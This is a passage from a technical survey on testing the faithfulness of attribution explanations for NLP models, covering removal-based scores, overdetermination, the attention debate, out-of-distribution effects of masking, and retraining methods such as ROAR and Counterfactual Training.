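In the either-word model, deleting only *excellent* or only *superb* changes nothing because the other word remains. Deleting both lowers the model's output by 0.85. The prediction depends only on these two words, yet *excellent* gets the same comprehensiveness score as *the*. So a model can use a word even when deleting that word alone has no effect. Sufficiency does distinguish *excellent* from *the*, because *excellent* alone keeps the output at 0.95.

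In the both-words model, *not* gets the highest possible comprehensiveness score although it is only half of the evidence. It fails on sufficiency, where its score of 0.85 is no better than the score for *the*. The model did use *not*, so here the effect of deleting it does imply use. But the effect doesn't show that *not* accounts for the whole 0.85, since deleting *bad* also produces a drop of 0.85.

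An effect can also come from the deletion itself. Suppose a classifier has learned to assign lower confidence to ungrammatical sentences. Deleting *the* would lower its confidence even if the word had contributed nothing except keeping the sentence grammatical.

Neither score penalises a rationale for being long. If the rationale is the whole review, keeping only the rationale leaves the input unchanged, so sufficiency is $m(x)_j - m(x)_j = 0$, a perfect score for any model and any text. In both toy models, comprehensiveness also reaches its maximum of 0.85, because an empty review contains none of the relevant words. Such a rationale doesn't show which words mattered to the prediction, so the scores are informative only if something else limits the rationale's length.

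The averaged (AOPC) scores partly solve the redundancy problem because computing them involves removing several tokens at once. A ranking with *excellent* and *superb* at the top gets credit once both are removed. But an attribution method that deletes one word at a time would give both words a score of zero and might rank them below words that barely matter.

### Overdetermination

The either-word model is a case of what philosophers call overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes, each of which would have been enough on its own. Overdetermination is a problem for theories that define a cause by what would have happened without it. In the best known of these, David Lewis's theory from 1973, one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Lewis considered such dependence sufficient for causation but not necessary, according to the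 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001).

Lewis's reason was preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and a backup would have produced it otherwise. For example, two assassins aim at a dictator, and one holds fire on seeing the other shoot. The shot kills the dictator, who would have died without it. Lewis handled this case by tracing the chain of events from the shot to the death. He thought people had no clear judgement about what caused what when two causes operate side by side, so such cases could not be used to test a theory. Whether the model used *excellent* may be similarly unclear when *superb* is also present.

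Halpern and Pearl (2013) answer this in *Causes and Explanations* with an example of two arsonists who drop lit matches in a dry forest. In one version either match alone would burn the forest down, and in the other it takes both, which is the same structure as the two toy models. They count each match as a cause in both versions because their test can change the circumstances. To test one match, they suppose that the other was never lit, check that the forest would still burn, and then ask what would happen without the first match as well. For the film review, this means deleting *superb*, confirming that the probability is still 0.95, and then deleting *excellent*, which lowers it to 0.10.

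They also require a cause to be minimal. For example, "lighting a match and sneezing" is not a cause of the fire, because lighting the match is enough. A similar requirement would rule out the whole review as a rationale. A longer version of *Causes and Explanations* adds that when two matches are lit, one of them is a reasonable explanation of the fire if either was enough, but not if both were needed. Sufficiency makes the same distinction in the toy models, where *excellent* is enough by itself and scores 0, while *not* depends on other words and scores 0.85.

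Testing every combination of words is rarely practical, since a 20-word review has more than a million of them. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, discusses the same difficulty for experiments on a network's internal components. He recommends testing sets of components and activating a component where it is normally inactive. For text, the equivalent of activating a component is adding *excellent* to a neutral review, which would immediately reveal the word's effect by raising the either-word model's output from 0.10 to 0.95.

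Mueller also cautions that the problem may be less common inside networks than the examples suggest. Researchers had found preemption, in the form of backup components that take over when others are disabled, but as of 2024 nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Causes in these models more often add up, and each has a measurable effect.

Redundancy in the text itself is easier to find. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) studied recurrent classifiers that weight each sentence of a document by attention. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the rest, and checked whether the predicted label changed. They then did the same with a randomly chosen sentence. On four datasets, the label stayed the same after both changes for 84% to 90% of documents. They think this is partly because documents repeat their evidence. For example,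 several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to classify it. The result still surprised them because these classifiers typically weighted ten sentences or fewer.

### What the tests assume

Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind the tests of faithfulness that researchers use.

| Assumption | What it states | What it licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way | Rejecting a method that explains two such models differently, or whose explanation leads to different decisions from the model's |
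| Prediction | A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar | Rejecting a method that gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs |
| Linearity | Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently | Treating a heatmap as possibly faithful, and testing it by deleting the parts it highlights |

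Jacovi and Goldberg classify comprehensiveness and sufficiency as relying on the linearity assumption, which includes the claim that parts of the input contribute independently. They don't endorse the assumption and note that it has attracted justified criticism. Both toy models violate it. If words contributed independently, deleting two words would lower the model's output by the sum of the drops from deleting each one alone. The separate drops add up to 0 in the either-word model and 1.70 in the both-words model, but deleting both words together produces a drop of 0.85 in each model.

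Removal tests also need something like the model assumption to count as evidence of how a model reasons. Two programs could implement the either-word model in different ways. One searches for *excellent* and looks for *superb* only if *excellent* is missing. The other searches in the opposite order. They return the same probability for every possible review, so every removal test gives them identical scores. But on a review containing both words, each program stops at a different word and never looks for the other.

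Halpern and Pearl describe a similar case. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. A description that includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke cannot show whose rock broke it, so Halpern and Pearl add which rock hit it. For a language model, the equivalent would be to examine the computation between input and output.

### The attention dispute

Researchers have mostly used these assumptions to conclude that a method is unfaithful when they find a case in which its explanation violates one of them. The dispute over attention began with such a case, in which altering the attention weights on a review moved the emphasis from *waste* to *was* without changing the prediction. Shuffling the weights on that review at random changed the output by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the prediction,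 so a heatmap that highlighted *waste* was misleading.

They also acknowledged that the altered weights might point to a second good explanation, in which case the original would be sufficient but not exhaustive. For the either-word model, for example, a heatmap that highlights *excellent* and one that highlights *superb* would both be right.

*Attention is not not Explanation* summarizes this objection as "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity". Reviews in its film dataset average 179 tokens, and the classifier combines all of their attention weights into one number, so many different sets of weights will produce the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the classifiers needed attention at all. When they gave every token equal weight, F1 on a news-topic task fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so changing the attention weights there could have shown very little. F1 fell further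 on hospital records for diabetes, from 0.775 to 0.706.

They then trained a new network to match the original's predictions while attending to different words, which answered their own objection to weights that no trained model would produce. On film reviews, its F1 score was 0.905, compared with the original's 0.902. Its attention differed from the original's by 0.62 on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. So a trained model can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention, as Jain and Wallace had suspected.

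But the original network's weights were usually more useful than the new network's. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave both sets to a simpler model that reads each word in isolation. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the new weights. The new weights also did much worse than the original ones on two of the other three tasks, but did just as well on the third, which involved types of anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that ordinary attention carries information about which words matter, but that whether this makes it an explanation depends on what one wants from an explanation.

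Serrano and Smith tested a narrower question, whether attention correctly ranks the inputs to the attention layer itself. They set attention weights to zero, starting with the largest, until the predicted label changed, then repeated this in an order based on gradients. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order changed the label sooner on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They describe attention as a noisy guide to importance.

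Later work did not settle the matter. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's training method failed to produce different attention patterns on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that a large difference between two attention patterns is ambiguous unless we know which explanations are plausible for the dataset, because the second pattern could be a legitimate alternative or an artefact of the search for one.

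Jacovi and Goldberg consider this style of argument unproductive, because every method will fail on some input. They would rather know where a method is faithful enough to be useful. It might work for film reviews but not question answering, or only for some predictions. One of Jain and Wallace's results fits this approach. When their network classified a patient as diabetic, altering its attention did change the output, probably because a few words are enough to indicate the diagnosis. Attention may be a reasonable explanation of those predictions even if it is a poor one elsewhere.

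Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are graded scores, but they measure how much a model's confidence changes, so they don't by themselves provide the graded measure of faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg want. For example, the score of 0 for *excellent* in the either-word model doesn't mean that the word is a completely unfaithful explanation.

### Three logic traps

Ju, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) that common ways of evaluating attribution methods rely on faulty inferences, and they demonstrate each faulty inference with an experiment.

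The paper first warns against treating human rationales as the correct explanation of a model's decision. A BERT model trained on RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions, reached 65.7% accuracy. When every question was replaced with an empty string, leaving only the passage and the answer options, the model gave the same answer as before on 64.0% of items. In most of these cases its confidence fell by less than 0.1. A person could hardly answer without the question, so a faithful explanation of this model might look absurd to a human annotator.

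This experiment is also a removal test, and it has the weakness shown by the either-word model. The tested model may use the question when it is present and rely on the passage and options alone when the question is missing. The conclusion about human rationales doesn't depend on this experiment, though, because a model can rely on a shortcut that no annotator would mark.

The next trap concerns removal tests directly. If a researcher deletes just one token, AOPC becomes the same calculation as leave-one-out, an attribution method that scores each word by the effect of deleting it. Ju and colleagues conclude that a removal test measures how closely one attribution method resembles another, and that this is not faithfulness. To show the consequences, they compared three methods on a BERT classifier of film-review sentences:

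- Leave-one-out deletes each word in turn.
- Marg swaps each word for alternatives that BERT considers likely, and averages the results.
- HEDGE keeps a span of words and replaces the rest of the sentence with padding tokens, which are blank fillers.

They found that any of the three could rank first, depending on the test. The scores below are AOPC values, and higher is better in every row.

| Change made in the test | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
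|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the top-ranked words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replace the top-ranked words with BERT's suggestions | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Replace the low-ranked words with padding | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

The order of the top two methods depended on whether the test deleted words or replaced them, and each did best when the test made the same kind of change as the method itself. Researchers who propose a new method and choose their own test can therefore favour it, perhaps without realising. The experiment covers only one classifier and one dataset, and Marg's lead under replacement is small. HEDGE came last under both deletion and replacement, so the results are not entirely arbitrary.

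The remaining trap is the prediction assumption, which holds that a model reasons similarly about two similar inputs if it gives them the same prediction. Some researchers reword a sentence slightly, see that the attribution scores change while the prediction stays the same, and conclude that the attribution method is unreliable. Ju and colleagues reply that the model's reasoning may have changed, since very different reasoning can easily lead to the same label when there are only two.

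To test this without relying on attribution scores, they built a model that selects 20% of a sentence's words and predicts from those alone. They then looked for rewordings that preserved the sentence's meaning and the predicted label but made the model select different words. For 31.8% of sentences, they found a rewording that changed 10% of the words and left no overlap between the old and new selections. When they changed 20% of the words, this rose to 50.5%. They counted a synonym as the same word, so replacing words with synonyms does not explain the result.

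Ju and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by testing attribution methods on models trained to resist such rewordings, and by excluding low-confidence predictions. They offer no similar fix for removal tests. They doubt anyone will find a strictly accurate measure, and want researchers to stop competing for better scores on unreliable ones.

### Models that select before they predict

Ju and colleagues treated the selected words as evidence of the model's reasoning because the part that makes the prediction receives only those words. ERASER exempted select-then-predict models from its faithfulness scores for the same reason. Jacovi and Goldberg object to such exemptions in principle. They consider "inherent interpretability" a claim that still needs to be verified, and would hold these models to the same standard as any other.

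*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* explains how a rationale can mislead even when the predictor receives only the selected words. Its example is the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose that *Iran* is strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data, and that the selector has learned to imitate human rationales. People would not give *Iran* as a reason, so the selector may classify the review as negative because of *Iran* but pass on *disappointed*, which is likely to produce a negative prediction.

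The rationale is faithful in the usual sense, because *disappointed* was the predictor's only input. Yet changing *Iran* to *Hawaii* would reverse the decision, so someone disputing it would argue about the wrong word. The coded selections that Yu and colleagues warned about are also possible. For one model, a classifier that saw only the positions of the selected words scored 69% on film reviews, where guessing would give 50%.

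The same problem can arise when the model uses no illegitimate shortcut. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a long, mixed review of a book holder that is sturdy but expensive, with clamps that fall off. One selector gives the predictor only the word *nice*, which leaves it nothing to decide, while another gives it a fair selection of praise and complaints to weigh. Both models label the review positive, and both rationales are faithful in the usual sense. But readers would expect the predictor to weigh the evidence, which only the second model does.

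Select-then-predict models also tend to make more mistakes than similar models that read the whole text. On a set of film reviews, the 2016 design made 22% more errors. People can usually highlight their reasons without judging any worse, so readers may not expect a model to become less accurate when it has to provide an explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe the problem using a distinction from social science between causal attribution, which identifies the chain of events behind a decision, and social attribution, the intent that people read into that chain. A reader may take a highlighted passage as a summary that the model made before deciding, or as evidence that it gathered afterwards to support a decision. An explanation is socially misaligned if it conveys causal information differently from how readers assume it does. Select-then-predict models cannot guarantee that either reading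 is correct, because the selector may decide first and then choose words that produce that decision. Researchers later applied the idea of misalignment to removal tests.

Making the rationales more plausible would not help, because rewarding a selector for convincing people encourages it to show *disappointed* even when the decision depends on *Iran*. Jacovi and Goldberg instead propose an order they call predict-select-verify. The predictor reads the whole text and makes its decision. A selector then picks a passage, and the predictor reads that passage alone to confirm that it leads to the same decision. Because the decision comes first, the selector can't influence it, and accuracy doesn't suffer. Readers can take the passage as supporting evidence.

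The verification step is a sufficiency test that checks the label instead of the probability. It would accept *excellent* in the either-word model and reject *not* in the both-words model. Both results are reasonable. It would also accept the whole review, so something else must keep the selection short. Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim that the selected passage contains all the evidence the predictor used.

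Their criticism gives researchers a reason to intervene on select-then-predict models rather than exempt them. Removing everything except *disappointed* from the predictor's input reveals nothing, because the predictor received only that word. Changing *Iran* to *Hawaii* in the original review and rerunning the whole system would expose the hidden reason.

### What a removal score states

Removal tests can still be valid despite these arguments if researchers draw narrower conclusions from them. Deleting *excellent* left the either-word model's probability at 0.95. This result describes how the model behaved under a specific change, and it holds regardless of whether *superb* kept the probability high or which word the program looked for first. Concluding that the model did not use *excellent* is a mistake without the further assumption that nothing else in the review could take the word's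 place.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, defend a similar position for attribution methods. They argue that every method depends on choices such as what it means for a feature to be absent and what to compare the input with, so its scores have meaning only relative to those choices. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which explanations of the same prediction had a median rank correlation below 0.5. They think it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices along with results.

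On this view, the three winners in Ju and colleagues' comparison don't contradict one another. Leave-one-out was best at finding words whose deletion matters, and Marg was best at finding words whose replacement matters. Ju and colleagues are right that neither result establishes faithfulness in general. But a removal score measures how the model responded to a changed input, not just how well one method agrees with another. The appropriate change depends on the question. Deleting a sentence tests whether the decision would stay the same without it, while substituting other words tests whether different wording would matter.

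The narrower claim does not by itself explain the original prediction. A judge who receives a forecast about a defendant wants to know why the model made that forecast from that file. Testing the model on the file with words removed helps to answer this only if the model processes the altered file in much the same way as an ordinary one. If the model was not trained on text with gaps, its output may change because of the gaps themselves.

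## Experiments on the unfamiliar inputs that removal creates

Deleting *movie*, *great* and *love* from the film review used earlier leaves the classifier with "This is. I it." Its training data probably contained nothing like this. Researchers call such a text an out-of-distribution input, and training does not guarantee how a model will respond to one. The model's confidence may fall because the deleted words mattered, or because the text is strange. It may also stay high even though nothing left in the text supports the prediction.

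### Confident answers to meaningless questions

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, found that models often stay confident on text that is meaningless to people. They used input reduction, which deletes the least important word, recomputes the importance of the remaining words, and repeats while the model's prediction stays the same. They explored several deletion orders in parallel to find the shortest inputs that preserved the prediction.

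One of their test passages described how Nikola Tesla spent John Jacob Astor's money on experiments in Colorado Springs. The question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", and the model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction left the passage unchanged but cut the question to the single word *did*, and the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. If we treat *did* as the rationale within the question, its sufficiency score is 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13. ERASER counts lower sufficiency scores as better, so this score is better than zero.

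On average, reduction left 2.3 words of a reading question, 2.3 words of a question about an image, and 1.5 words of a sentence that the model had to compare with another. The models' confidence fell slightly on two of these tasks and rose on the third. People's F1 score on the reading questions fell from 81 with the full questions to 32 with the reduced ones, and their accuracy on the image questions fell from 76% to 41%. When people had to choose between a reduced input and a random selection of the same number of words, they picked each about half the time.

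One interpretation of these results is that the models really do ignore most of the question. In one example, a passage says where each of two American football teams practised, and the question asks about the Broncos. *Broncos* was the first word removed, yet the model remained about 90% confident in the right answer. Feng and colleagues blame the model, not the attribution method, which correctly gave a low score to a word that the model barely used. The reduced sentences also produced the same prediction 81% of the time in a network with a different design, so they are not just quirks of one network. The sentence-comparison dataset is known to contain shortcuts that both networks could have learned.

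The other explanation, which Feng and colleagues favour for most of the nonsensical inputs, is that the models are overconfident. Ordinary training rewards high confidence in the right answer and includes no texts on which the model should be unsure. If so, a confident answer to *did* is weak evidence of how the model handled the full question. This is a particular problem for sufficiency, because measuring it always involves running the model on a fragment.

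The proposed repair was to train the models further, rewarding uncertainty on reduced inputs and correct answers on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed. After this training, reduction left an average of 5.0 words of a reading question, and the question about Tesla shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Training on randomly shortened inputs did not have this effect. But on the other two tasks, the remnants still averaged fewer than three words. The repair also rests on the assumption that the remnants should not be enough for a prediction. If a model had been relying on a shortcut in one of them, the extra training would change that behaviour instead of revealing it.

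### Removing features and training again

Unfamiliar inputs can also make a model fail when they still contain the information it needs. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested an image classifier that was 76.7% accurate on ordinary photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new classifiers on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information needed for the task, and the original classifier failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

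They concluded that a removal test without retraining cannot separate the loss of information from the strangeness of the input. Their alternative is called remove and retrain, or ROAR:

1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace a share of the top-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train new classifiers from scratch on the altered training images, and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
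4. Compare the result with that of a random ranking.

A good ranking makes accuracy fall faster than a random ranking does. By this standard, gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random.

Hooker and colleagues also checked ROAR on artificial data, where they knew which features carried information. Each data point $x$ had 16 features:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

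The label depends only on whether $z$ is positive. The vector $a$ is zero except in four places, so only four features contain $z$. The noise $\eta$ reaches all 16 features through the vector $d$, and $\epsilon$ adds smaller, independent noise to each feature. Hooker and colleagues tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed these features, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held steady until all 12 were gone.

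They presented this as a success for ROAR, but the formula allows a less favourable reading. The 12 features contain $\eta$, so a linear model can use them to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. The original model would have done this, and removing the 12 features disrupted its calculation. A retrained model can cancel the noise by comparing the four remaining features with one another. ROAR correctly shows that a model can learn the task without the 12 features, but not that the original model ignored them.

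The main objection to retraining, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledged, is that the new model is not the one under study, although it has the same architecture. They replied that if accuracy drops even after retraining, the removed features very probably informed the original model too. If accuracy does not drop, the features may have been useless, or others may have carried the same information.

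### Recursive ROAR for text

Redundancy is a serious problem for ROAR on text. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose a model relies on *great*, and an attribution method correctly ranks that word first. ROAR masks *great* and trains a new model, which learns to use *liked* instead. Performance stays high, so the correct ranking appears unfaithful.

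Their method, Recursive ROAR, ranks the words again after each round of masking and retraining. Once *great* is masked, a faithful explanation method should rank *liked* near the top, and the next round masks it. On Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, ordinary ROAR underrated a linear model's own weights as an explanation. With Recursive ROAR, the result for those weights matched the result for the known correct ranking.

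Madsen and colleagues masked text in steps of 10%. To score an attribution method, they measured the area between its performance curve and the curve for random masking, then divided it by the corresponding area for an ideal method, whose first step would lower performance to the level of a fully masked text. A score of 0% means the method did no better than random masking, and 100% means it matched the ideal.

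Across eight datasets, no attribution method was consistently best. On pairs of sentences, integrated gradients scored −14% for a recurrent network and 57% for RoBERTa, a Transformer model. For the recurrent network, attention was the best method on those pairs, at 37%, but on single sentences from film reviews it scored 16% and integrated gradients scored 38%. A method's good result on one model and task is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another.

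Masking can also create clues about the correct label, because the attribution method selects the tokens that best explain that label. In negative reviews, for example, it marks *bad* as important, and the procedure masks the word. If *bad* remains in some positive reviews, a retrained model can learn that it indicates a positive review. This leak can make performance rise as more text is masked, as it did on one question-answering task when 60% of the tokens were masked. According to Madsen and colleagues, the leak can make an attribution method look worse than it is but not better.

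The objection about the changed model still applies to Recursive ROAR. It measures how well an attribution method tends to work for an architecture on a dataset, not whether the method explains a particular deployed model. It also requires retraining at every step, which Madsen and colleagues considered difficult for large language models. Retraining may not rank attribution methods fairly either. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR scores have a persistent bias linked to blurriness.

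### Random seeds and untrained mask tokens

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that unfamiliar inputs are a problem but reject Hooker and colleagues' account of why. They argue that if replacing certain words changes a fixed model's prediction, the replacement must be the cause, because everything else stayed the same. A model trained on such inputs might respond differently, but it would be a different model.

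Hase and colleagues offer a stronger argument, based on what people expect from an explanation. Someone who sees *great* highlighted expects to learn how the model came to treat that word as evidence. That should depend on the training data and how the model learned from it, not on the random numbers that set its initial weights. On familiar inputs, training largely overrides the effect of those numbers. Unfamiliar inputs are unlike the training data, so the random numbers have more influence on the model's output, and therefore on any explanation or score computed from it. Hase and colleagues call this a case of social misalignment, a term they borrow from Jacovi and Goldberg.

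Their clearest example is a BERT model that learns to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. To test a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with the mask token, so the model's input is only a mask token. Every explanation of this model depends on its output for that input, which never appeared in the dictionary.

For example, suppose two such models, trained from different random seeds, both rate *great* as positive with a probability of 0.97, but one happens to give the lone mask token 0.50 and the other 0.90. The comprehensiveness of *great* is then 0.47 for the first model and 0.07 for the second, even though both learned the same thing about the word.

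### Five ways to take a word out

If some replacements are less strange to a model than others, choosing well might reduce the problem. Hase and colleagues compared five replacement methods.

| Replacement method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Attention mask | The full text, with attention to the removed tokens set to zero so that they cannot influence the rest |
| Mask token | The text with a placeholder in each gap |
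| Slice out | A shorter text, with the tokens deleted |
| Zero vector | The text with a list of zeros in place of each removed token's vector |
| Marginalise | Many versions of the text with the gaps filled by words that a language model considers likely, with the predictions averaged |

Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT models and ten RoBERTa models, each from a different seed, on each of two datasets, one of film-review sentences and one of sentence pairs. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. Removal takes away information and makes the text strange, so accuracy alone doesn't show how unfamiliar an input is. But every replacement method was tested with the same tokens removed, and they attribute the differences in accuracy between methods to the replacements.

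The attention mask and the mask token did best. Slicing tokens out, the most literal reading of ERASER's formula, was up to 4.7 points less accurate than the attention mask for RoBERTa on film reviews. With BERT on the same data, the zero vector was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token.

Marginalising was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, although it produces the most natural text. One possible reason is that a plausible replacement word is not always neutral and can itself be evidence for a label. If a language model fills the gap in "The film was ___" with *dull*, it replaces the removed opinion with a new one, which can also affect the classifier's prediction.

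### Counterfactual Training

Choosing a better replacement for removed tokens does not fix the mismatch between training and test inputs, so Hase and colleagues changed the training. Their method, Counterfactual Training, adds a second copy of each text in a training batch. The copy has the same label as the original but keeps only 5% to 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. Removing tokens according to an attribution method would be closer to the later tests, but some methods need hundreds or thousands of model runs per text, which is too slow during training.

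Across six datasets, this method lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points. Accuracy on texts with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacement methods almost disappeared. Unlike ROAR, the method produces a single model that people can both use and test, one prediction at a time.

The training also changed the faithfulness scores. Hase and colleagues looked for good rationales by random search, which scores up to about 1,000 random selections of tokens and keeps the best. The table shows the comprehensiveness of the rationales this search found for BERT models, multiplied by 100, so 50 here means 0.50 on the scale used earlier.

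| Dataset | Ordinary training | Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (pairs of sentences) | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| BoolQ | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| Evidence Inference | 42.8 | 26.5 |
| MultiRC | 35.3 | 22.2 |
| FEVER | 32.5 | 18.8 |

On BoolQ the score fell by 24.16 points. Sufficiency changed little on most datasets, but on SNLI it worsened by 16.92 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make good scores easier to reach, because it is easier to find words whose removal pushes the model's confidence to an extreme. They warn against preferring ordinary models for their higher scores.

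The fall may also have another cause. The shortened copies keep their original labels even when the decisive words are missing, so the model learns to predict the label from whatever evidence remains. Such a model will lose less confidence when a rationale is removed, even if all its inputs are familiar. The comparison shows that training on incomplete texts has a large effect on the scores, but it can't show how much of the original score was due to unfamiliar inputs alone.

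Random search was also surprisingly strong on sufficiency, where it did better than LIME in 9 of 10 comparisons across five datasets and both kinds of training. The largest gap was 21.5 points, on ordinary models for SNLI. On comprehensiveness, LIME did better in 7 of the 10. These results are consistent with ERASER's baselines, in which LIME easily outscored random rankings, because a random ranking is a single guess, whereas random search makes many guesses and scores each one with the measure used in the evaluation. Hase and colleagues gave every method roughly the same amount of computation, so the sufficiency results mean that fitting a linear model was often a less effective use of it than trying random selections.

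Hase and colleagues' parallel local search was the only method that consistently outperformed random search. It starts from ten random selections, makes small changes to each, and keeps a change if the score improves. Its advantage over random search was up to 7.6 points on sufficiency and 17 on comprehensiveness. Hase and colleagues recommend using it on models that have had Counterfactual Training, and think it reasonable to optimise the scores directly once the inputs are familiar to the model.

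They acknowledge that Counterfactual Training may not remove all influence of the random seed, and that it does not help someone who needs to explain a model that is already in use and cannot be retrained.

### Models that accept any amount of masking

Counterfactual Training covers only a few removal rates. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea to all of them. During fine-tuning, when a general language model learns a specific task, they left half of each batch intact. In each text in the other half, they masked a randomly chosen share of the tokens, between 0% and 100%. They call the result a faithfulness measurable model because it is built to let researchers test explanations of it directly.

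They fine-tuned RoBERTa in this way on 16 datasets. Performance on ordinary texts did not fall, but training took about twice as long, and the larger version of RoBERTa sometimes failed to learn two artificial tasks.

A simple check is to mask the whole text. Only its length remains, so a model should do about as well as always guessing the most common label. Models with masked fine-tuning reached that level, but models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse, so the masks were distorting their predictions.

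Madsen and colleagues also used a statistical test, which earlier work on the problem had lacked, to check whether masked inputs were unfamiliar to the model. They recorded the range of internal values that the model produced on randomly masked texts, then checked whether its values on the test texts were unusual. They repeated this for each attribution method, because masking the most important words differs from masking words at random. Masked inputs consistently passed the test only for models with masked fine-tuning. The test can detect unfamiliar inputs but cannot prove that inputs are familiar. It also flagged a few fully masked texts on which the models performed normally.

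After checking the inputs, they ran the procedure from Recursive ROAR without its retraining, so that the scores describe a single fixed model. Most attribution methods beat random masking. On film-review sentences, a gradient method scored 40% and leave-one-out scored 171%. Leave-one-out can score above 100% because it distinguishes words that support the label from words that oppose it. Masking only the supporting words can push the model to the opposite label, so that it performs worse than it would with no information.

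Leave-one-out had an advantage here because it ranks words by masking them, and the test also masks words. Ju and colleagues' objection that tests favour attribution methods similar to the tests therefore still applies, even with familiar inputs. Madsen and colleagues argue that their training makes masking-based methods more faithful because the masks no longer confuse the model. They could not test this directly, since by their reasoning any score for an ordinarily trained model would be invalid.

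### Large language models

RoBERTa is a masked language model, pretrained to fill in masked words, so its pretraining inputs included mask tokens. Most current chatbots are decoder-only models, which are trained to predict each token from the ones before it, and their training data may not have included any mask tokens.

Researchers disagree about whether masks are neutral for large language models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) masks *green* in "He is a green hand" and asserts that this removes the word's meaning without out-of-distribution effects. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) report in *ICE* that masking produces degenerate outputs in models that generate text token by token, so they avoid it. An altered prompt may also lead a model to refuse the task (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026), a failure that a classifier with fixed labels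 cannot have.

Basu and Chakraborty compare two kinds of intervention. One deletes every token outside the rationale. The other, called retrieval infill, replaces those tokens with tokens from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out words that indicate a label. They then measure how much of the original prediction survives:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{rationale}) - s(\text{empty})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty})}$$

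Here $s$ is the model's score for its original answer. In the worked example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50. When deletion leaves only *gorgeous* and *seductive*, the score is 0.72, so retention is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. With infill instead of deletion, the score is 0.61 and retention is 0.39.

They repeat the calculation for 50 random selections of the same size and report how often the rationale scores better than a random selection. In the example, it does so 92% of the time under deletion and 68% under infill. Comparing with random selections cancels out any damage common to all remnants of that length. It doesn't correct for cases where removing the rationale leaves a stranger remnant than removing a typical random selection would.

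The experiments covered seven language models and four English datasets. For attention-based rationales, switching between deletion and infill moved the win rate across the 55% threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 cases. The most extreme case was a Llama 3.2 model on e-SNLI, where the win rate was 86% under deletion and 43% under infill. On long film reviews, by contrast, most models had higher win rates under infill. A Qwen model had a win rate of about 77% on e-SNLI under both interventions, and this agreement is better evidence than either result alone. Across attention-based and gradient-based rationales, 18 of 56 deletion results were worse than random.

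In another experiment, Basu and Chakraborty used ERASER-style scores to judge which steps of a model's written reasoning mattered. They counted a comprehensiveness score above 0.5 as a pass. The result disagreed with their own test in 53 of 120 cases, and the ERASER-style score was more favourable in 49 of these. Removing almost anything hurt the models, so random selections also scored well. However, Basu and Chakraborty chose the 0.5 threshold themselves, whereas DeYoung and colleagues set no pass mark and published scores for random selections as a comparison.

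Basu and Chakraborty leave the model unchanged because they want to know whether an explanation is faithful to the model as deployed. Training the model on altered inputs would instead show how it behaves once such inputs are familiar. Their method measures how much a conclusion depends on the choice of intervention, but it cannot show which to trust when deletion and infill give different results.

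### Controlling how much text remains

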